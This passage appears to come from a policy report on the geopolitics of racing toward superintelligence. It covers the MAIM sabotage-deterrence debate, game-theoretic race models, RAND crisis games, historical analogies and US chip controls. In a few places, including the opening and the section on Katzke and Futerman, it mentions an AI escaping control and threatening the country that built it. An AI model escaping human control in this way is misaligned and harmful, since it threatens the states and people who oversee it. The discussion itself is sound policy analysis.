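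They expect even the leader's allies to be gravely concerned about an intelligence recursion, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. Unlike the fear of domination, which depends on the leader's apparent intentions, this fear depends on how careful the leader seems. An ally that fears an accident would probably try other ways to influence the project long before sabotage, such as complaining and making new rules, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

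The claim that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage is also too strong as a general rule. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union spied on the American programme and built its own bomb rather than attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that a few dozen early atomic bombs gave the United States much less power than superintelligence would. But that answer makes their claim depend on rivals believing that superintelligence would be decisive, and many officials still do not believe this.

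### What would count as crossing the line

Nuclear deterrence has a trigger that everyone can recognise, a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent. The leader could advance in steps that are each too small to justify sabotage, so a rival might never find the right moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that disruption would be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by themselves. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that most projections put the time at months to years. They also say that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical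 infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The grid is a weak comparison because potential attackers may have had other reasons to leave it alone. A large blackout is also a single event that everyone would notice, whereas human researchers' share of a laboratory's work could shrink gradually, from half one year to a tenth the next and a hundredth the year after. A foreign government would find it hard to tell when the researchers had stopped mattering. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and concludes that it falls short.

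The leader's identity matters more when the red line is vague. India might see the automation of 90% of a laboratory's research as ordinary commercial progress if the laboratory was in California, but as a bid for dominance if it was in Beijing.

### How well rivals can see each other's projects

A rival also has to find out what the leader is doing. Jason Ross Arnold explains why this is difficult in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm might matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come too quickly to detect, or be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring could raise tensions.

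According to Arnold, a state might miss a real breakthrough and end up dominated, or sabotage a harmless project, such as a national cloud service, and start a needless conflict. Because missing a breakthrough could be so damaging, a frightened government might act on weak evidence.

The leader's identity could affect whether a rival government believes a warning from its spies. Suppose the government thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader is secretly close to superintelligence. Its spies would notice a real breakthrough 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If they raise the alarm, the chance that it is right is 4.5/(4.5 + 9.5), or about 32%. If the government distrusted the leader more and started from 20%, the same alarm would have an 18/(18 + 8), or about 69%, chance of being right, and the government would probably believe it.

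The leader's identity also affects how much rivals' spies can learn. Arnold thinks American and other Western laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, because their security is poor and open societies place more limits on counterintelligence. China might therefore judge an American lead more accurately than the United States could judge a Chinese one. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which reveals much about their progress. An American laboratory that is easy to spy on is also easier to sabotage, so easy access would prevent some attacks based on misjudging its progress but make other attacks more likely to succeed.

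Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect inspections and other verification to reduce the problem. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make projects easier to observe, but a state that has promised to sabotage threatening projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful intelligence than one that has promised to wait, so each false alarm would do more harm.

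### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in an early response that threats of this kind are not credible. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also block the attack, which would give each side a reason to hurry. A country that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project a rival destroyed, so it might as well keep going. Both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

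A leader could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This complicates the argument of Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite similar American threats as proof that vague warnings work. If those warnings protect the power grid, they might also protect American data centres.

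Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all this would take years and slow the leader down. They also think threats would be useful even against a leader determined to continue, because the leader would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. If it refused all inspection, other states would learn that it was hostile.

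Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept that sabotage would be the aggressive act. They reply to Rehman and his colleagues, who called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", that the phrase better describes an attempt to gain total dominance. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and they note that most people in 1930 would have thought mutual assured destruction absurd.

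The critics are probably right about missile strikes, since few governments would risk nuclear war over a project whose purpose they could not be sure of. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about cyberattacks, because states already hack each other often and usually avoid war over it. However, cyberattacks might only delay the leader by a few months, which would help a rival that was close behind and expected to catch up, such as China, much more than one that was years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise this, and suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading project or stealing its models.

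### Making AI projects harder to attack

Mazarr also doubts that the arrival of superintelligence will create a single moment of danger. He expects it to come in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its military use. In the earlier model, the shift in power each year would then be small enough for the leading actor to compensate its rivals. Although he thinks the gradual pace will be obvious enough to calm most political leaders, he accepts that a government expecting a sudden shift might still try to undermine its rival's project.

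He wants countries to protect their AI industries against attack and to pledge not to attack each other's. He thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes a similar approach for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow anyone down.

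Protecting a leading AI project against attack conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Rivals have less reason to attack a well-protected project because an attack is less likely to work. But protection takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose the ability to stop the leader has a reason to act before the work is finished. Protection is safest if the leader starts early, while few people think superintelligence is close, or if it protects its project against strikes but still lets outsiders inspect it.

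Delaney also points out that if a country made cyberattacks on its projects impossible, a frightened rival would have only more violent options left. He suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should therefore avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, though someone who wants the United States to win should do the opposite. A less secure project would also be easier for terrorists and criminals to steal from, and Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want to prevent such theft.

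### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | How it might change with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States gets superintelligence | About 70% | Lower if the leader shared its AI or had little interest in China |
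| China's sabotage or attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | Lower if China trusted the leader, but higher if it feared less retaliation |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Depends on the leader's own politics |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, and perhaps by much longer. The same figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China both fears disempowerment and delays the American project. The United States does not back down in 40% of those cases, so there is about a 17% chance of a worse outcome, in which successful sabotage is followed by a confrontation.

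Trust matters most in the second premise, that China would act. Delaney's main reason for thinking it would is that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards. Delaney gives no estimate for other leaders, but if China trusted the leader more and the chance that it would act fell from 60% to, for example, 20%, the chance of successful sabotage would fall from 42% to 14%. The chance that MAIM slowed the leader would fall from about 25% to about 8%.

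His reasons why China might not sabotage a leading AI project mostly don't depend on how China views the project's leader. China might fear a war, expect to catch up or steal the leading model, or see no clear point at which to act. An international body could not threaten nuclear retaliation, so China might be more willing to sabotage an international project than an American one, even if it trusted the international one more.

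The third premise would look different if China were leading. Delaney expects the American government to negotiate partly because voters would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. China's leaders do not face elections, though they might be just as afraid of war. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI facilities would seem less extreme. Many of the attacks on nuclear programmes also happened during wars.

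The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points would reduce the result from 25% to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%.

### The leader's own reasons to attack

Most of the debate about MAIM assumes that the country behind will attack the one in front. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that the opposite may be more likely. These two RAND researchers studied how AGI might lead to preventive war. A passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their framework:

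1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, its speed and how long it would last.
2. How effective the different ways of preventing the shift would be.
3. How much each of them would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the other state seems inevitable.

These correspond roughly to the quantities that set the attack threshold. The first three could be the same for any leader with the same technology and defences. The leader's identity mainly affects the fourth, since a government is more likely to expect conflict with an old enemy than with an ally.

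Burdette and Demelash then considered three scenarios for how these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. They kept both findings when they republished the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

This is less at odds with Delaney's 42% than it seems. He counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage that cause a six-month delay, and most of these would fall well short of war. Sabotage could therefore be fairly likely even if war is not.

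A state that already has AGI has advantages as an attacker. It knows what the technology can do, while a state without AGI has to guess, and it may have better cyberweapons and defences against retaliation. Suppose a challenger has a 90% chance of catching up, an attack on it has an 80% chance of working, and the leader would lose 5 by attacking and 50 if the challenger used its new AI against it. The leader's attack threshold is then 5/(0.9 × 0.8 × 50), or about 0.14. The rival in the middle row of the earlier table had a higher threshold, 0.33, even though it stood to lose twice as much.

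But if the challenger had nuclear weapons that the leader's AI could not disable, the leader's loss from attacking might be 50 rather than 5. The threshold would then be above 1, so the leader would never attack openly. States without nuclear weapons or powerful protectors would be most at risk. Some US officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to keep the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States did not, even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

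Other states would probably take the leader's temptation to attack into account. If China expected the United States to attack any country that came close to matching it, China would have an extra reason to sabotage the American project early or to hide its own. France might not worry about this, because the United States let it build nuclear weapons while trying to stop other countries from building them. Rivals thus judge a leader partly by how it treated earlier challengers, and hostile states may have learned from the 2025 strikes on Iran to expect force. An international body with sole control of superintelligence would face the same temptation, and if its members had told it to prevent competing projects, its mandate could include using force to keep its monopoly.

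Burdette and Demelash found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes that advisers who tell politicians AI could transform the world might therefore make war more likely, but that keeping quiet would leave politicians unprepared. MAIM has the same problem, since it cannot deter anyone until governments believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to attack over.

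### Models and crisis games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the choices facing the United States and China. In its models, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds further instability. The game below, with invented payoffs, shows how two countries can end up sabotaging each other even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

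| | Country B refrains | Country B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Country A refrains | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| Country A sabotages | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 6 by sabotaging and 5 by refraining. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by sabotaging. The same is true of B, so both sabotage and get 2.

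The result depends on how the countries feel about each other. If they were friends, falling behind might be worth 3 instead of 1, because neither would expect the other to abuse its lead. Getting ahead through sabotage might be worth only 4, because it would ruin the friendship. Each would then do better not to sabotage, whatever the other did. A model of only the United States and China assumes they are hostile, so it can show why they might sabotage each other but not whether another pair of countries would.

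Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, considers how American or Chinese leaders might respond if the other side seemed about to win, and what they might do if they won and then faced a challenge. It concentrates on preventive action and finds that uncertainty can increase or reduce the pressure to attack. A government unsure of its rival's progress might strike in case the danger was real, or hold back in case it wasn't.

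RAND has also run exercises in which people have to make such decisions. According to Girven, its team held 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which suggests an average of at least 13 players per session. Someone acting as the American national security adviser led the discussion, and the players worked out what the crisis meant for the United States and how the country should respond.

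*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these scenarios, a simulated crisis called Two Moonshots. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash, and is useful because the players had to choose a policy rather than only describe a theory. But people who already favoured a hard line may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage, so the belief may not have caused the aggression. The players also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly, so real leaders might choose differently.

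These exercises put players in the position of American officials, so they are better evidence of how the United States might treat a challenger than of how China or India would treat an American lead. A game could measure the effect of the leader's identity by giving some groups a scenario in which China leads and others one in which Britain or an international project does, with everything else the same. Running it with Indian or Brazilian officials as well would show whether they feared the same leaders as the Americans did, and whether they would act on that fear.

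## Racing to catch up and staying out of the leader's rules

Governments that fear a leading power have rarely attacked it. More often, they have built their own version of whatever gave it the advantage or refused to accept the rules it proposed.

Racing to catch up and staying out of the leader's rules usually cost less than an attack. In the middle row of the earlier threshold table, an attack cost the rival 10 and made sense only if the rival put the chance of abuse above 0.33. Suppose the rival instead spent 12 on its own AI programme and earned back 10 by using the AI in factories, hospitals and its army, for a net cost of 2. If the programme had the same even chance of protecting the rival as an attack did, the threshold would fall to about 0.07, so the rival would race even against a leader it mostly trusted. If the programme earned back everything spent on it, the rival would develop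 AI whoever led.

A government also needs less certainty to race than to attack, because it can expand a programme as the evidence of danger grows and cancel it if the danger passes, whereas a missile strike is irreversible. If it stays out of the leader's rules, it gives up only the benefits of membership and can usually join later. Most countries cannot afford to race at the frontier of AI, so staying out may be the only one of these responses open to them.

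### When friends race and when distrust makes it worse

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries. Each chooses whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry, which means spending less effort on reducing the risks. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. The model needs four quantities:

- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
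- B is its value to the other country, which adopts it later.
- x is the chance that a careful country comes first if the other one hurries. It is less than a half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either hurries, for example because somebody loses control of the AI.

If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that hurries alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1−x, a gain worth (0.5−x)(A−B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier sabotage game, and both hurry although both would be better off if neither did.

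The model gives both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, so it does not include hostility. A lower B can represent hostility, because coming second to an enemy is worse than coming second to a friend. The table uses invented numbers to show one country's payoffs when A is 20 and x is 0.25.

| Relationship and shared danger | B | c | Both careful | It hurries alone | The other hurries alone | Both hurry | Result |
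|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, low danger | 12 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 15 | Both race |
| Friends, higher danger | 12 | 3 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 13 | Both can stay careful |
| Enemies, higher danger | 4 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 5 | 9 | Both race |

The friends in the top row race because they value first place and see little danger in hurrying. When the danger is higher, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Enemies facing that higher danger still race, because neither will accept coming second.

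Even a country in the middle row, where the two are friends, should stay careful only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above two in three. That threshold is (0.5−x)(A−B)/c, so it would rise to 83% if mild distrust lowered B to 10. If B were 8 or below, the country should not stay careful even if it were certain that the other would.

Distrust on one side can be enough to start a race. Suppose India would get only 4 from coming second to China, while China would get 12 from coming second to India, and c is 3. India then hurries whatever China does. China would have been willing to go slowly, but it now gets 11 by staying careful and 13 by hurrying, so it hurries too.

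Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many years, with some chance each year that AGI does not arrive. Countries then care about what they earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. If that chance is 90%, the enemies in the bottom row would stay careful as long as careful development earned each of them at least 0.12 more a year than hurrying. But if hurrying earned 0.12 more, the friends in the middle row would race. When AGI seems distant, commercial profits can therefore matter more than who is ahead. Companies often make more money by releasing products early, so these profits may encourage racing.

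Repeated play also lets countries punish each other for hurrying, which can sustain cooperation if they can detect the hurrying. Root, however, finds that repeated play makes the rivalry between the United States and China worse, though cooperation might become possible if the two countries face risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to other actors.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

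Americans who want to race for superintelligence usually argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both claims for the sake of argument and conclude that they are also reasons not to race.

They first argue that better security would not remove the danger of a rival attacking the leader's project. If the rival's spies could not steal the leader's research, the rival would have more reason to attack. If they could, the rival would keep up and the leader would gain little by racing.

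A race could avoid this danger if the rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no reason to fear that the rival would build it first. The leader might try to hide its project, though a huge data centre is hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

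Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI could bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly. Researchers would then have little time to learn how to control it, and an uncontrolled AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That could make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose its democracy by racing to protect it from China.

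They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, like the friends in the middle row of the table, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would hold back if it were confident enough that the others would too. Inspections would not have to be perfect, because the more a race would harm everyone, the less confidence each state needs.

The argument works well against anyone who holds both assumptions and thinks the dangers are large. A government that thought its scientists would almost certainly keep control could still prefer to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese advantage as bad as losing control, they build it.

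They might decide differently if the other country were Britain. If they trusted Britain not to abuse its advantage, they would worry only that it might lose control of the AI. If the chance of that were still 10%, the danger from holding back would be 10% of 20%, or 2%, and the United States would do better to leave the project alone. Who is likely to lead can therefore determine whether a state races, even when it would not determine whether the state attacks.

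### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union started a small nuclear weapons programme during the Second World War, while it was still an American ally, after its spies told it about British and American work. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a much larger effort. The war had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined much of the country, but the programme got the scientists, uranium and prison labour it needed.

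The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, though American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. The Soviets had saved time by copying an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied. They also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

Britain also raced to build a bomb, although it did not expect an American attack. It had helped to build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, and in January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own. They wanted influence in Washington and did not want to rely on the United States to defend them against the Soviet Union. The United States resumed sharing in 1958, and Britain later bought American missiles instead of developing its own. The leader could therefore end much of its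 ally's duplication by sharing. Stalin would probably not have given up his bomb programme for a similar offer, because he would have had to trust the United States to keep supplying him.

### Alternatives to American GPS

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of satellites that anyone can use for free to find their position. Other governments still spent billions on replacements. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and even after that it could deny the signal to a region during a war.

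European governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that Europe would otherwise become a technological vassal of the United States. Most of these governments were American allies and did not expect the United States to use GPS against them in a war. They feared dependence and also wanted contracts for European companies.

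The United States objected at first, partly because an enemy might use Galileo's signals. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make the systems compatible, and the Europeans changed their plans so that the United States could jam Galileo on a battlefield without jamming its own military signal. Japan was even more accommodating and launched satellites that mainly improve GPS over Japan.

China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou navigation system in 2000 and completed global coverage in 2020. A retired Chinese officer later said the army had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996, and blamed American interference with GPS. His account is unconfirmed, but it suggests how some Chinese officers saw the danger of relying on GPS. China also invested in Galileo, the European navigation system, from 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive parts. China was willing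 to rely partly on a European system while building its own, so it distrusted some suppliers less than others.

Both Europe and China therefore built an alternative to GPS, which they could use for free. The leader's identity affected the terms on which they built it more than the decision to build. Europe made a military concession that China would not have made, and continued to use GPS alongside Galileo. American allies that fear dependence might build their own AI in the same way, while sharing safety standards and intelligence with the United States.

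### American chip controls

In AI, the leader has also tried to slow its rival. The United States has been expanding its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though not steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the rule for Chinese companies abroad, and the main relaxation is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

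| Date | American action | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Required licences for chips going to Chinese companies outside China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing system, then dropped it in May | None |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case | Looser |
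| May 2026 | Reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied | Clearer |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The November rule closes a gap in the others. A Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H200s combined. For comparison, companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

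The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that dealers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters can avoid this requirement. American allies had protested against the worldwide system of January 2025, which left some of them, including Poland, out of its most favoured group. A leader that limits its rival's access to chips can thus give other countries a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

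#### Do the controls slow China or confirm its fears?

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are struggling to get enough computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its November target for launching its GLM-5.5 model, and the new rule could delay it until 2027.

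These accounts come from unnamed people. Besides the chip problem, Z.ai was late because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping distillation. Before the latest delays, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) had warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Chinese companies are also finding ways to use fewer chips. In November, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size.

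The American and Chinese governments describe the controls differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed.

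The commerce ministry had made a similar protest in June (*China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026). Chinese officials already believed that the United States wanted to contain their country, so the November rule probably confirmed their view more than it changed it. The rule may have done more harm to their trust in Trump's promises. If an agreement between the two presidents does not prevent new restrictions, Chinese officials have less reason to rely on a future agreement about superintelligence.

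China already wanted its own chips before American export controls began. It created a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and added a third round of about $47 billion in 2024. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. The controls therefore did not create China's drive for self-reliance, and relaxing them would not end it. But they gave the many Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia's chips a reason to help build up Chinese suppliers.

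The controls look most useful to the United States if superintelligence arrives within a few years, before China can make enough good chips. If it takes decades, China may become self-sufficient, and the United States would have lost both its influence over China's chip supply and some of its sales.

Slowing a rival can also make an attack more likely. If controls raised the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage from 0.6, as in the middle row of the threshold table, to 0.7, the attack threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.29. The rival would then attack even the more trusted leader, whose q was 0.3. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's judgement, not a prediction by Chinese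 officials, but the connection is plausible because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### Refusing the leader's rules

China has responded to American dominance of AI partly by founding its own organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai a year later, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The United States did not join. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

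Little in the treaty is controversial. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says members want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, and will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although China usually calls for the UN to lead on AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. He said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

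In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The Trump administration is willing to make some agreements with China, its main rival, such as the guardrails Trump announced after meeting Xi, but it is not willing to give an international body authority over American companies.

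Earlier agreements help show whether the two governments object to the rules or to the country proposing them. Of the texts below, only the WAICO treaty was legally binding.

| Agreement | Main sponsor | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Netherlands | Supported | Supported |
| Political declaration on military AI, February 2023 | United States | Supported | Did not join |
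| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Britain | Supported | Supported |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States | Supported | Supported |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | China | Supported | Supported |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | Refused | Supported |
| WAICO treaty, July 2026 | China | Did not join | Joined |

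In 2024 the United States and China each supported a resolution that the other had proposed, so countries do not always reject a rival's proposals. But these resolutions asked little of either country and came through the UN. The United States then refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit, even though France, an ally, was one of its sponsors. Trump had just replaced Joe Biden, and his vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack excessive regulation. The change in American policy therefore had more to do with the content of the rules, and with who governed the United States, than with fear of the sponsor.

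China's choices in February 2023 are better evidence that the sponsor matters. China supported the Dutch call to action on military AI but not the declaration the United States launched at the same summit. The American text was more specific, however, so China may have objected to its details.

WAICO is a different case because its stated aims are so general. American officials would probably distrust any AI body with headquarters in Shanghai, and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan made it their job to counter Chinese influence in international organisations. China's sponsorship made them more certain to refuse WAICO any real authority, but they would probably have refused it to a similar body in Geneva too.

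Membership is also weak evidence of whom a country would accept as the leader. Joining requires almost nothing of a government, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. Brazil and Indonesia joined in July and appeared on the American licensing list in November. Both still have reason to buy American chips and use Chinese models, and neither has had to choose which country it would trust with superintelligence.

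## Why many states accepted American primacy after 1945

In the late 1940s, the United States had about 45% of the world's economic output and, until 1949, the world's only nuclear weapons. States have often allied against one strong enough to dominate them, as they did against Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany. The Soviet Union resisted the United States and built its own bomb and its own bloc. But Western Europe and Japan became American allies and remained so after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

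G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks the way the United States used its power explains much of this acceptance. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he argued that the alliances outlasted the Soviet threat because American leaders had accepted limits on their own power and tied their country to others through joint institutions. His book *After Victory* (2000) compared the American case with earlier peace settlements.

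### A bargain between strong and weak states

A state that wins a major war suddenly has far more power than its neighbours. Ikenberry writes that it can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to build an order they will support willingly. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To win their support, the leading state limits its own use of power, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. It does this mainly through institutional binding, meaning rules and joint bodies that constrain both the leader and the other members.

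Both sides have reasons to refuse this bargain. The leader gives up some of its freedom, and the weaker states become more entangled with a country they fear, when they could wait for its power to decline and then get better terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how a leader and weaker states could both gain from agreed rules. Suppose they divide 100 a year. For twenty years the leader is strong enough to take 80, but it spends 15 a year forcing the others to comply, so it keeps 65. Then its lead fades and it gets only 40. If both sides instead accept rules that give the leader 60 every year, it loses 5 a year at first and gains 20 a year later. The weaker states get 40 a year instead of 20 while they are rebuilding, and in return they accept 40 instead of 60 later.

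The leader in this example accepts the rules because it expects to decline. If it thought its lead would last forever, it would do better to take 65 every year. Ikenberry expects a large lead to make the bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. But a lead that seemed permanent would leave the leader with much less reason to restrain itself.

Both sides will also be tempted to cheat. The leader could gain 5 a year by breaking the rules while it is strong, and the others could gain 20 a year by breaking them once it is weak. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at solving this commitment problem. He blames the failure of a proposed security guarantee in 1815 mainly on undemocratic governments' inability to make binding promises, and his clearest example is the erratic personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander I. He thinks a bargain was within reach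 in 1919, but that Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power helped to ruin it.

Only the 1945 settlement came close to Ikenberry's model. With just one clear success, it is hard to separate the effect of the democratic governments from the effects of the size of the American lead and the Soviet threat.

### How the United States limited its own power

Ikenberry's *Getting Hegemony Right* gives several reasons why American power worried other countries less than its size might suggest. Foreign governments can follow American debates in the press and in Congress, so American policy seldom surprises them. The president also shares power with Congress and the courts, which makes it hard for one person to act abruptly or aggressively.

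Foreigners can also lobby the American government. In his 1990 bestseller *Agents of Influence*, Pat Choate complained that Japanese ministries and companies were manipulating American politics. Ikenberry thinks this access was a strength of American leadership, because Japan had less reason to resist a country whose decisions it could influence.

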